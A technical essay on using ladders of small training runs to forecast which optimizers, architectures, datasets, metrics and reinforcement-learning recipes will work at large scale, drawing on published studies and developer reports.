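The same reasoning suggests that no single correction for batch size can suit every direction. Of 216 rules tested for adjusting Muon's hyperparameters to larger batches, the best at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend for AdamW. At 1 and 2 million tokens, leaving the learning rate unchanged and raising the weight decay worked better.

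If two optimizers' curves cross on a ladder where the batch grows with the model, the cause may be the batch size rather than the model size. A team can check by repeating the comparison on one small model with several batch sizes. But in the experiment by Dang and colleagues, the run with a batch of 2 million tokens had only about 800 steps, compared with about 13,000 at the smallest batch. A target run with large batches usually has far more steps, so the switch to Shampoo they saw may not carry over.

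### Architectures and training data

Concern about testing architectures at a single size goes back several years. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Tay and colleagues that the best architecture can change across scales.

The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer is a milder case, because only the size of the Transformer's lead changed with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves and estimated that the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels. Earlier estimates range from 20 to 60 times. A ladder would not have changed the choice, but it would have helped decide how much effort to put into the new design. In the same experiments, the gain from using Adam instead of plain gradient descent stayed roughly constant with scale. This doesn't contradict the Muon results, which concern different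 optimizers and much larger models.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct warning against small tests of training data in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They built 23 datasets from one web crawl. Fourteen were filtered, for example to remove near-duplicates or garbled pages, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten, in most cases mixed with natural text. They then trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a separate scaling law, with terms for model size and data, to each dataset.

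Changing the data altered both the exponents and the constants of the fitted curves. The two tended to rise together, so the curves often crossed. The best proportion of rewritten text also changed with compute. Ardalani and colleagues recommend ranking datasets by their scaling curves and checking the choice at or near the intended scale.

The crossovers are less certain than the measurements behind them because they come from projected curves. Training a model of the study's largest size, 8 billion parameters, on its largest token count, 200 billion, takes about 10^22 FLOPs. The group's plots mark the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly 4,000 times as much. The fitted irreducible loss also ranged from 0.05 to 1.35 among filtered versions of the same crawl. This wide range suggests that the fits estimated irreducible loss poorly, which makes such long projections unreliable.

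### The case for one small run

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested how often small runs lead to the right decision. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 training corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they determined which was better by comparing the 1-billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

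*Decision accuracy* is the share of pairs of corpora for which the prediction picks the one that wins at the target size, so guessing would score 50 percent. Ranking the corpora by the results of 150-million-parameter models gave a decision accuracy of about 80 percent. Each of those models was trained on 100 tokens per parameter and used about 2 percent of a target model's compute.

Magnusson and colleagues then tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes. The main one fitted a curve of loss against compute for each corpus, and a second curve that converts loss into accuracy. None of the eight led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at one size with the same compute. Curves for different corpora often seemed to cross, but the group found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise in the tests. If real crossovers had been common over this range, ranking at one size would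 not have worked so well.

This is good evidence that a ladder can be a poor use of compute when choosing data, but the evidence has limits. The target had only about 44 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter models, so crossovers at larger scales would not show up. The extrapolation methods also treated each corpus separately, so shared errors had less chance to cancel than in a fit to the ratio of two losses. Decision accuracy counts every wrong choice equally, even though some of the mistakes in the remaining 20 percent of pairs may have mattered very little.

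Wesanekar and colleagues at Meta report similar results for models that rank items in a social media feed. They measure how much each proposed change raises or lowers the loss relative to the baseline, first in a reduced model and then at full scale. They compare the prediction error with the *noise floor*, which they define as the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged baseline.

For the smaller of their two models, they tested 14 changes. Assuming that each change would have the same relative effect at full scale as in the reduced model gave an average error of 0.87 times the noise floor. Eight of the changes had effects smaller than the noise floor, though, so predicting no effect would have been just as close for those. The other six are better evidence, because the reduced model ranked them all in the right order.

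The small run was not enough for the larger model, which uses about 35 times as much computation per prediction. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the noise floor, first for the raw result of the small run and then after curve fitting.

| Model and quantity predicted | Raw result | With curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, clicks | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Larger model, clicks, first output | 2.15 | 0.70 |
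| Larger model, clicks, second output | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Larger model, conversions | 0.95 | 0.85 |

A conversion is an action such as a purchase. For the larger model, the test covered only seven changes.

The curve fitting here uses one reduced model, whereas a ladder uses several sizes. It extends that model's training curve to the point where the model would stop improving, based on the shapes of past training curves. The improvement on clicks therefore shows that an unfinished small run can mislead, but it doesn't show whether several model sizes would help. The reduced models also used 12 and 21 percent of the compute of the full runs, which is a lot by the standards of language-model ladders.

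### When a fitted slope pays off

These results conflict less than they seem to. A forecast from one run assumes that a candidate's advantage will stay the same at larger scale, so it is biased if the advantage changes. Fitting a slope to a ladder of runs removes that bias but adds random error, so the ladder gives the better forecast only when the bias is larger than the added error.

In the three-rung example, the rungs are at C = 1, 10 and 100, the target is at 1,000, and each measured loss has a random error of 0.005 nats. The *drift* is the change in compute efficiency for every tenfold increase in compute. The table gives the typical error in the forecast of compute efficiency at the target, combining bias and random error.

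| Drift per tenfold compute | One run at C = 1 | One run at C = 100 | Line through three rungs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 3% | 10% | 7% | 9% |
| 6% | 18% | 9% | 9% |
| 12% | 36% | 13% | 9% |

If there is no drift, the smallest run gives the best forecast, because an error in nats matters least where the reducible loss is largest. The ladder gives the worst. The ladder's line becomes more accurate than a run at C = 100 when the drift reaches about 6 percent. It becomes more accurate than a run at C = 1 at just under 3 percent, but it takes 111 times the compute. With a spread of 0.01 nats instead of 0.005, these thresholds would double.

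For a better forecast to change the decision, the drift must also be large enough to erase the candidate's lead before the target. A candidate with a 40 percent lead at C = 1 and a downward drift of 3 percent would still be about 28 percent ahead at C = 1,000. With the same drift, a candidate with a 5 percent lead would be behind. So a ladder matters most for candidates close to the baseline on the largest rung, and for those that look slightly worse but are catching up.

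Matrix-based optimizers probably drift enough to change the decision, at least against AdamW, since their lead fell by about 12 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. The Transformer variant that grows during training, which Chen, Vegesna and colleagues tested, gained about 9 percent per tenfold increase. Their boundary operator alone gained about 6 percent, which is close to the threshold in the example. Changes to the basic design, like the one from the LSTM to the Transformer, can drift much more, though the better design may be ahead from the start.

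The effect of a change is more likely to vary with scale if the change interacts with something that grows along the ladder. An optimizer, for example, interacts with the batch size and the number of steps. A method for stabilizing deep networks may do little until the network is deep. A strict data filter forces the target run to repeat text, and the harm from repetition seems to grow with model size. A team with a reason like these to expect a different effect in a large run should test the change on several rungs.

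Scale seems less likely to change the choice between ordinary web corpora, at least over a factor of about 40 in compute and with enough text to avoid repetition. It also seems less likely to change choices about minor Transformer components, such as those that Gundlach and colleagues reverted one at a time with little effect on the slope. In both cases, a team could test many candidates at one well-tuned size and run the ladder only for the few it wants to include in the target run. The evidence for dividing decisions this way is thin, because few studies have trained both candidates at a scale large enough to show which is better.

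A team can also use the slope only if it passes the significance test that Held and colleagues recommend. With this rule, a team in the example would usually ignore a drift of 3 percent and often detect one of 12 percent. The rule fails when a real drift is too small to detect on the rungs but becomes significant over a long extrapolation.

### How the metric affects the decision

The threshold rises with the noise, so which metric you choose can matter as much as whether you run one rung or several. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) studied this with the models from DataDecide and several other model families.

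A benchmark's *signal* can be defined as the difference between the best and worst scores among a set of similar models, divided by their average score. Its *noise* is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the average. Accuracy can change noticeably between checkpoints even when the model has almost stopped learning. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model varied by 1.7 percentage points across its final 30 checkpoints.

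The ratio of the two quantities predicted how often small models picked the right corpus, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither quantity did so alone. A benchmark is useful when the differences between corpora's scores are large relative to how much each score fluctuates.

One way to raise the ratio is to measure the probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting how many answers it gets right. *Bits per byte* is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The table gives the decision accuracy of models with 150 million parameters when the target model has 1 billion.

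| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval, writing code | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH, harder mathematics | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains are largest where small models almost never produce a correct answer. On the two mathematics benchmarks, ranking corpora by the usual score was no better than chance, because nearly all the differences in score were noise. The probability that models assign to the correct answer differs between corpora long before the models can solve the problems.

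In these figures, the metric changed for the large models as well as the small ones. The 90 percent for Minerva MATH means that bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones. It does not show that small models can predict which large model will solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues kept accuracy as the target and changed only the small models' metric, decision accuracy rose to about 80 percent for code but stayed close to chance for mathematics.

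They also found that the best metric depends on the size of the small model. For most small models, the probability of the correct answer worked at least as well as accuracy. Once the models used more than about a tenth of the target's compute, accuracy and other metrics that penalize wrong answers tended to work better. A team that chooses a metric on its smallest rung may therefore need a different one for the largest rungs.

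Some of the noise is easy to remove without more training. When Heineman and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's last few checkpoints, decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average rose from 68.9 to 71.3 percent for models with 60 million parameters. A shorter test can also be a better guide than a longer one. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, using only the 16 subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratio improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. Many of the subjects with low ratios also contained wrongly labelled answers.

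## What a ladder of loss measurements misses

A change can lower the loss on every rung of a ladder and still be a bad choice. The loss measures how well a model predicts held-out text, but developers care more about whether the model can solve problems, and the two don't always improve together. Developers also need the target run to finish without breaking down. After that run, most models go through further training that no longer aims to predict text.

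### From task loss to accuracy

A small model often scores close to chance on a difficult test, so its accuracy is a poor guide to a large model's. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) use an intermediate quantity instead. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, define the *task loss* as the bits per byte of a test's correct answers. They first fit the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to predict the task loss L from model size and training tokens. They then predict accuracy from the task loss with an S-shaped curve:

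accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L_0))).

The fitted k is negative, so accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, climbs steeply as it falls, and then levels off.

Their ladder has four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Beam's ladder holds this ratio constant, but they varied it because their targets had much higher ratios. One target had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and trained on 5 trillion. The sixteen small runs together used 3.2 percent of the smaller target's compute and 1.3 percent of the larger one's. The table compares the forecasts with the measured accuracy, in percent.

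| Test | 7 billion, forecast | 7 billion, actual | 13 billion, forecast | 13 billion, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa, social situations | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
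| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The errors averaged about 4 points but ranged from 0.3 to 11.1. On ARC-Challenge, both steps made the predicted accuracy too low for the smaller target. The first overestimated its task loss by 7.0 percent, and the second would have underestimated its accuracy by 7.6 percent even with the correct loss.

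The difference between the two targets was easier to forecast than the score of either one. The ladder correctly predicted that the larger model would do better on seven of the eight tests, including the two ARC tests, where its score forecasts were worst. On the eighth, OpenBookQA, the larger model did slightly worse. Much of the error cancelled, as it does when two methods are compared on the same rungs. But these two models share a recipe, and choosing between recipes is harder.

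The task loss also ignores the wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues note that earlier work had identified this as a major obstacle. On these tests, a model gets a question right if the correct option has the lowest loss. Suppose a small model's loss is 1.00 on the correct option and 1.05 on the best wrong one, while a larger model's losses are 0.90 and 0.85. The larger model has a better task loss but gets the question wrong.

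Replacing the task loss with a measure that covers all the answer options helped on some tests but raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3 to 18.3 percent for the smaller target model. Using the loss on ordinary web text cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9 to 1.4 percent but raised it on HellaSwag from 1.4 to 4.5 percent. No intermediate quantity was best for every test.

A team can at least identify doubtful forecasts before the target run. For each test, Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Across tests, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the second step's error on the smaller target. They had already excluded two other tests because accuracy did not rise steadily with scale on the ladder.

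### Tests that follow no simple trend

Averaging over many tests makes prediction easier. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models and predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error rate on 17 tests to within 1 percentage point. That model took 20 times the compute of the runs used for the fit. They caution that individual tests can be difficult to predict. With less than a tenth of the compute they used to fit test errors, they could predict the loss of a run 300 times larger than all the runs in the loss fit combined.

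They had also chosen the 17 tests from a set of 46 because a model with only 154 million parameters could score at least 10 points above chance on them. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked for a smooth relationship between accuracy and the loss on held-out text on all 46 tests, and found one for only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, accuracy fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

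The 39 percent includes only tests whose trend becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so it leaves out tests with a sudden rise even if an S-shaped curve would fit them. The same test can behave differently in different experiments. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean trend in those of Magnusson and colleagues, who used more answer options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's models, probably because their losses covered too narrow a range. A team therefore has to check each test in its own set-up before relying on a forecast.

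Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate step causes much of the trouble. The researchers, at Apple, predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. If Q is 0.30 at compute C = 1 and 0.45 at C = 10, then −log Q falls from 1.20 to 0.80, which is 0.66 times its earlier value. Another tenfold increase in compute should reduce it by the same factor to 0.53, so Q would be 0.59.

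They fitted this formula to models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute as the largest run in the fit. The average error over twelve tests was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on a science test to 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They also compared the direct formula with two versions of the two-step method. In that comparison, the direct formula's average error was 1.5 points rather than 2.0, while the two-step versions had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the larger errors to the second step amplifying errors from the first.

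This success doesn't overturn the finding about the 46 tests, because the twelve were popular tests on which the models made steady progress, and the fit left out every run less than 5 points above chance. The forecasts became unreliable below a level of compute that differed between tests. Models trained only on web text stayed near chance on code and mathematics, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Krajewski and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models or models that had gone through further training.

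### A better measure for reasoning

Scores on reasoning tests are the hardest to forecast from small models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which extrapolating from a small model would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems drifted downwards as it trained on more text, while larger models steadily improved.

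Their method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts a worked solution written by a much stronger model. Some parts of a solution, such as equations, matter more than others, such as line breaks and numbering, so rBridge multiplies the small model's loss on each token by a weight based on how confident the stronger model was in that token. Koh and colleagues found that small models predicted these solutions much better than they predicted the tests' own reference answers, probably because the solutions look more like ordinary text. Adding phrases such as "Final Answer:" made the measure less useful, since they rarely occur in training data.

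The rBridge paper tested its method on the 25 corpora from DataDecide, using proxy models with fewer than 100 million parameters and a target model with 1.2 billion. rBridge ranked 80.8 percent of the pairs of corpora correctly and needed at least 100 times less compute than the other measures to reach the same decision accuracy. However, this experiment used only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because harder reasoning benchmarks were too noisy even at the target size.

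The evidence on harder tests comes from targets with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Koh and colleagues compared small and large models at matching points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens of the same data. For the 32-billion target, rBridge scores from the 1-billion model tracked the target's accuracy better than the accuracy of a 7- or 13-billion proxy did. This is useful for deciding whether more training is worthwhile, but it is weaker evidence about choosing between datasets, since both models generally improve with more training. The group applied the fitted relationship to only one other dataset, because each additional pair of models took thousands of GPU hours to train.

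### Why a change of data needs its own test

When the training data is fixed, two models that reach the same loss usually score about equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other trained for longer, so loss is a reasonable way to compare optimizers or architectures. In the pre-norm comparison, for example, accuracy followed the same trend against loss in both designs.

Changing the training data breaks this link because the loss is an average over different kinds of text. Suppose a model trained on corpus X has a loss of 2.40 on web pages and 1.20 on code, while one trained on corpus Y has losses of 2.45 and 1.00. If the validation set is nine-tenths web pages and one-tenth code, the model trained on X has the lower average loss, 2.28 against 2.31. If it is half code, the model trained on Y does, 1.73 against 1.80. The team can't tell from either average which model would do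 better on a school mathematics test. A new optimizer is more likely to lower both losses, so the mix of text in the validation set matters less.

Lourie and colleagues (2025) found such reversals in real models. They compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions asked in conversation. When they measured loss on text from C4, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models at the same loss, but when they measured loss on computer code, the RedPajama models scored lower. The models and test scores were the same in both comparisons.

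A team testing new data therefore needs a validation set for each kind of text it cares about, and tests of the abilities it wants the model to have. Reflection AI also keeps its in-house code and web validation sets free of text that appears in the training data. For a test that small models can't pass, the task loss or a measure like rBridge can show progress earlier, but the team still has to check that the chosen measure tracks accuracy in larger models trained on similar data.

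### Training that breaks down in large models

A loss forecast also depends on the target run behaving like the smaller ones. Some large runs fail even with hyperparameters that worked on every smaller model.

One common cause is growth in the attention scores, or logits. A Transformer turns these scores into weights with the softmax function, which makes each token's weight proportional to e raised to its score. Suppose 999 tokens have the same score and one other token's score is 5 higher. That token gets 13 percent of the weight. If the query and key vectors all double in length, every score quadruples, the lead becomes 20, and the token gets more than 99.999 percent. Attention then effectively copies from a single token, and training can collapse. Researchers at Google encountered this in an image model with 22 billion parameters and fixed it by normalizing the queries and keys before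 multiplying them.

The scores that a model gives to possible next tokens can also all drift to very negative values without immediately affecting the loss, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Developers can prevent this with *z-loss*, a small penalty that keeps the softmax's denominator close to 1.

Loss spikes are sudden rises in loss that often reverse quickly. In a direction with curvature h, plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηh at each step, so the distance grows if ηh is greater than 2. Curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit of 2/η, and the weights then jump to a flatter region. Adam divides its updates by an estimate of the typical gradient size, and a similar limit applies to the curvature after that division. If the estimate adapts too slowly, updates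 can become too large and cause a spike. Lowering Adam's β2 setting makes the estimate adapt faster. Beam's value of 0.857 averages over about 7 steps, compared with about 20 at the common value of 0.95.

Mixture-of-experts models can also fail when the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, because the others then learn little. To prevent this, Beam adds a bias to each expert's routing score. Each training step raises the biases of underused experts and lowers those of overloaded ones by a fixed amount. Reflection AI found that routing could still become unstable in large models, particularly late in training. It suspected that the fixed adjustments kept disturbing the router after the balance had largely settled, so it held the size of the adjustment constant only during warmup and then reduced it to zero along a cosine curve. The company reports that this made routing much more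 stable, including at Beam's full size. By the end of pretraining, the busiest expert received only 4 percent more tokens than it would have under an even split.

### Provoking the failures in small models

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found a way to study two of these failures without training a large model. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, they trained small Transformers at learning rates up to 0.3, far above the usual range. Attention scores grew out of control as they had in much larger models, and normalizing the queries and keys fixed the problem. The researchers also reproduced the drift in the output scores in a model with only 2.4 million parameters, and z-loss prevented it.

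The method works because the learning rate at which training fails gets lower as models grow. A small model at a high learning rate can therefore resemble a large model at an ordinary one. To summarize the risk, Wortsman and colleagues defined *learning-rate sensitivity* as how far the final loss exceeds the best loss, averaged over a thousandfold range of learning rates. Sensitivity increased with model size, and it increased faster with depth than with width.

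They also predicted that a model would diverge before they trained it. At each learning rate, they plotted the largest attention score against model size and fitted a curve. Every run with a score above about 10,000 had diverged. The curve for a learning rate of 0.01 put a model with 4.8 billion parameters above this level, so they trained one without normalized queries and keys, and it diverged. Separately, they forced the attention scores of a 10-million-parameter model to different sizes. The loss got worse at about 1,000, and by 10,000 the model did worse than one that uses only the previous token. This suggests that a team could find the score at which training fails without first seeing large runs fail.

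Hyperparameter transfer does not remove the need for such tests. In one set of experiments, μP kept the best learning rate nearly constant across widths but did not make models less sensitive to departures from it. Training at high learning rates still required normalizing the queries and keys.

Some of these lessons are still used in Beam, which normalizes its queries and keys and applies a form of z-loss to its router. Wortsman and colleagues also found that Adam's default ε of 10^(−8) was too large for big models. Lowering it to 10^(−15) improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a high learning rate, and Beam uses 10^(−16).

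But fixing the known problems did not make Beam stable. Even with normalized queries and keys, a few values after the attention layers became extremely large. Reflection AI added a gate that multiplies the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1, starting at about 0.08. It also normalized the output of every layer and kept the running total in 32-bit arithmetic. Removing the adjustable scale from the normalization would have strictly limited the attention scores, but it made the model worse at handling longer texts.

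Nobody seems to have tested directly whether high learning rates in small models would reveal these newer problems. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than sudden spikes, and their models had no router that could become unbalanced. A failure that appears only after trillions of tokens may be hard to reproduce in a short run at any learning rate.

The method is still worth adding to a ladder because it takes little compute. A team can train the baseline and the candidate on a small rung at several times their best learning rates and see which fails first. It can also record the largest attention score on every rung and extrapolate it along with the loss. A candidate that lowers the loss but makes the scores grow faster with size may be too risky for the target run.

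### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A pretraining ladder cannot show which methods will work best in reinforcement learning, the stage that usually follows pretraining. In this stage, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning can now take more processor time than pretraining. Reflection AI pretrained Beam in under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, then used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning.

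Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a way to forecast these runs. They measured the *pass rate*, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. Since it can't exceed 100 percent, they fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

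R_0 is the starting pass rate, and A is the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula separates a method's final pass rate, A, from how quickly it gets there, which depends on B and C_mid.

A fast method can level off at a low pass rate. The table gives two invented methods that both start at a pass rate of 0.20. The fast one has A = 0.50, C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2. The slow one has A = 0.60, C_mid = 4,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.5.

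| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 4,000 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A team that stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the fast method, although the slow one overtakes it before 7,000.

Khatri and colleagues found that letting a model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but improved its final performance. Larger batches also did worse at first and better later. On some outside tests, runs with small batches stopped improving while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising, so the pass rate can be misleading, much like pretraining loss.

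Other choices mainly affected the speed of training. For example, one method of keeping the processors busy while the model generates answers let training reach about the same level sooner. By contrast, computing the network's final layer in 32-bit arithmetic raised the estimated final level from 0.52 to 0.61. The estimate varied by about 0.02 across three repetitions of one recipe, so noise could explain a gain of 0.01 but not this gain of 0.09.

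The effect of a choice also depended on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most reversals, including the return to lower precision, hardly changed the final level and mainly slowed training. An ablation on a weak baseline can therefore exaggerate how much a change would improve a good one.

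To test the forecasts, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and successfully extrapolated it to 45,000. These extrapolations are much shorter than those made with pretraining ladders. Each also predicted a longer run of the same model on the same problems, not the results of a larger model. The mixture-of-experts model reached a considerably higher final level, but the study leaves to future work how this level depends on model size.

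Estimating the final level early in a run is difficult for the same reason that estimating irreducible loss is. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the formula reduces to

R − R_0 ≈ (A − R_0)·(C/C_mid)^B.

If B is 2, doubling the total gain A from 0.3 to 0.6 and raising C_mid from 2,000 to 2,828 leaves this expression unchanged. At 500 GPU-hours, the full formula gives gains of 0.0176 and 0.0182. This difference is far too small to measure, although one method will eventually gain twice as much as the other. Measurements provide little information about A until the curve starts to bend.

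Many reinforcement learning runs may end before their scores plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the compute most teams can afford. It describes a simpler formula, in which the pass rate rises by a constant amount each time compute doubles. Both this formula and the one with a plateau fitted its data very well. Forecasts to about twice the compute were reliable for mathematics but varied more for coding and planning. Reflection AI reports no sign of a plateau in Beam's scores after roughly 7 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning.

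The simpler formula has no final level, so it can't predict that a fast method will stop improving first. Applied to the invented methods at 2,000 and 4,000 GPU-hours, it predicts pass rates at 100,000 GPU-hours of 0.86 for the fast method and 0.84 for the slow one. Both values are much too high, and the ranking is wrong. Until at least one curve bends, a team can reasonably use these measurements to choose a method for a run about twice as long, but has little basis for choosing one for a run 25 times as long.

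## How AI developers use ladders before a large run

Developers have far more ideas for a large run than they can test near full size. They usually test changes separately on small rungs, combine the ones that pass, and train the combination on a larger rung. If it does as well as expected, it becomes the new baseline, and they fit a new curve and test the next set of changes against it.

Magic, which trains models for coding and for automating AI research, describes how it tests changes in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). For each change to the model, optimizer or data, it trained three models spanning a factor of 100 in compute, and kept the change if a fitted power law suggested it would help at scale. Every few weeks it trained a model with all the changes kept so far at a tenth of full scale, and every few months it trained one at full scale.

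Magic had also looked at the public NanoGPT speedruns, in which people compete to train a very small model as fast as possible. These give quick feedback, but the company found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, and that it could remove some features that most language models have without harming large-scale performance. It gives no examples of either.

### From separate tests to a new baseline

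Microsoft calls its version of this routine a hill-climbing machine. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. The number of layers determines the rest of each model's shape. Researchers test every change against the latest ladder and include the ones they accept in the next ladder.

Most of the company's architecture tests use 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, although the main run used about 865. Each test therefore needs several times less compute, but may overstate the benefit of changes that help a model learn more from each token. Researchers test new datasets in two ways. In the first, the dataset makes up half of the training mixture, which shows what it contributes on its own. In the second, researchers add it to the full mixture on the ladder, shrinking it so that it repeats as often as it would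 in the target run. A dataset can do well in the first test and add little in the second if other sources already cover the same material.

Microsoft AI usually measures compute efficiency in FLOPs, because measuring it in training time would favor established designs, whose software has been optimized for years. But training time matters when the company has to use its existing hardware and software. The model's final design alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary ones. An alternative with experts in every layer, including one expert that processes every token, had a compute efficiency of 1.03 in FLOPs but only 0.82 in training time, so the company kept the alternating layers.

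Developers don't always choose the option with the largest gain on the ladder. Raising the number of experts from 256 to 512 gave a compute efficiency of 1.19, and raising it to 1,024 gave 1.35. The company chose 512 to balance the model's quality against the efficiency of training and running it.

### What a bundle can reveal

Testing changes separately doesn't show how they combine. Suppose ten changes each have a measured compute efficiency of 1.06 on the lower rungs. If their effects multiply, a model with all ten should reach 1.06^10, or about 1.79. The team trains that model on the next rung and compares its compute efficiency with the projection.

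The result is likely to be lower, even if every change keeps its benefit at the larger size. Two changes may fix the same problem, so the second adds little. The team also selected the changes because they measured well, and some did so by luck. Suppose the true effects of all proposed changes average zero with a standard deviation of 3 percent, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. A change measured at 6 percent then has an expected true effect of 3 percent, and ten such changes should multiply to 1.34 rather than 1.79. Training the bundle gives a new measurement without this selection bias, which the team can use to correct its forecast before the large run.

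It is much harder to tell from a bundle which change failed. If nine changes keep their benefit and one loses it entirely, the bundle reaches 1.69 instead of 1.79. That 6 percent difference is barely above the 5 percent that Reflection AI attributes to noise. When the shortfall is larger, a team can train half of the bundle, check whether the problem is in that half, and keep halving. This finds a single bad change among ten in about four runs. It can fail if the problem comes from two changes that conflict, because the problem disappears once they are in different halves.

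While developing Beam, Reflection AI also used each new baseline to see how the latest recipe affected later stages of training. These included midtraining, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning and, in Beam's case, extended the length of text the model could handle. Developers can therefore find a change that lowers the pretraining loss but causes problems in later stages before they start the large run.

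A developer that relies on many gains depends heavily on how well they combine. Magic attributes its progress to tens of changes whose effects multiplied, and estimates that its September 2026 recipe is 505 times as compute-efficient as its late 2024 recipe. Fifty changes of about 13 percent each would produce that figure. The estimate is the company's own and doesn't include a breakdown by change.

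### Forecasts of the final loss

Once the recipe is settled, the team can extend its curve to the target and forecast the final loss. Reflection AI reports that Beam matched its predicted performance on in-house sets of code and web text, and that the recipe scaled predictably over four orders of magnitude of compute. That range includes Beam itself, which used only about fifteen times as much compute as the next-largest run. The company shows the match in a plot published with the finished model and gives no numerical error.

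The Delphi suite, released in 2026 by the open research project Marin, provides stronger evidence. Its main author is Will Held, who also led the work on relative scaling laws. Before training the largest model, Marin published a forecast of its final loss. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 628 billion tokens, using about 10^23 FLOPs. The actual loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

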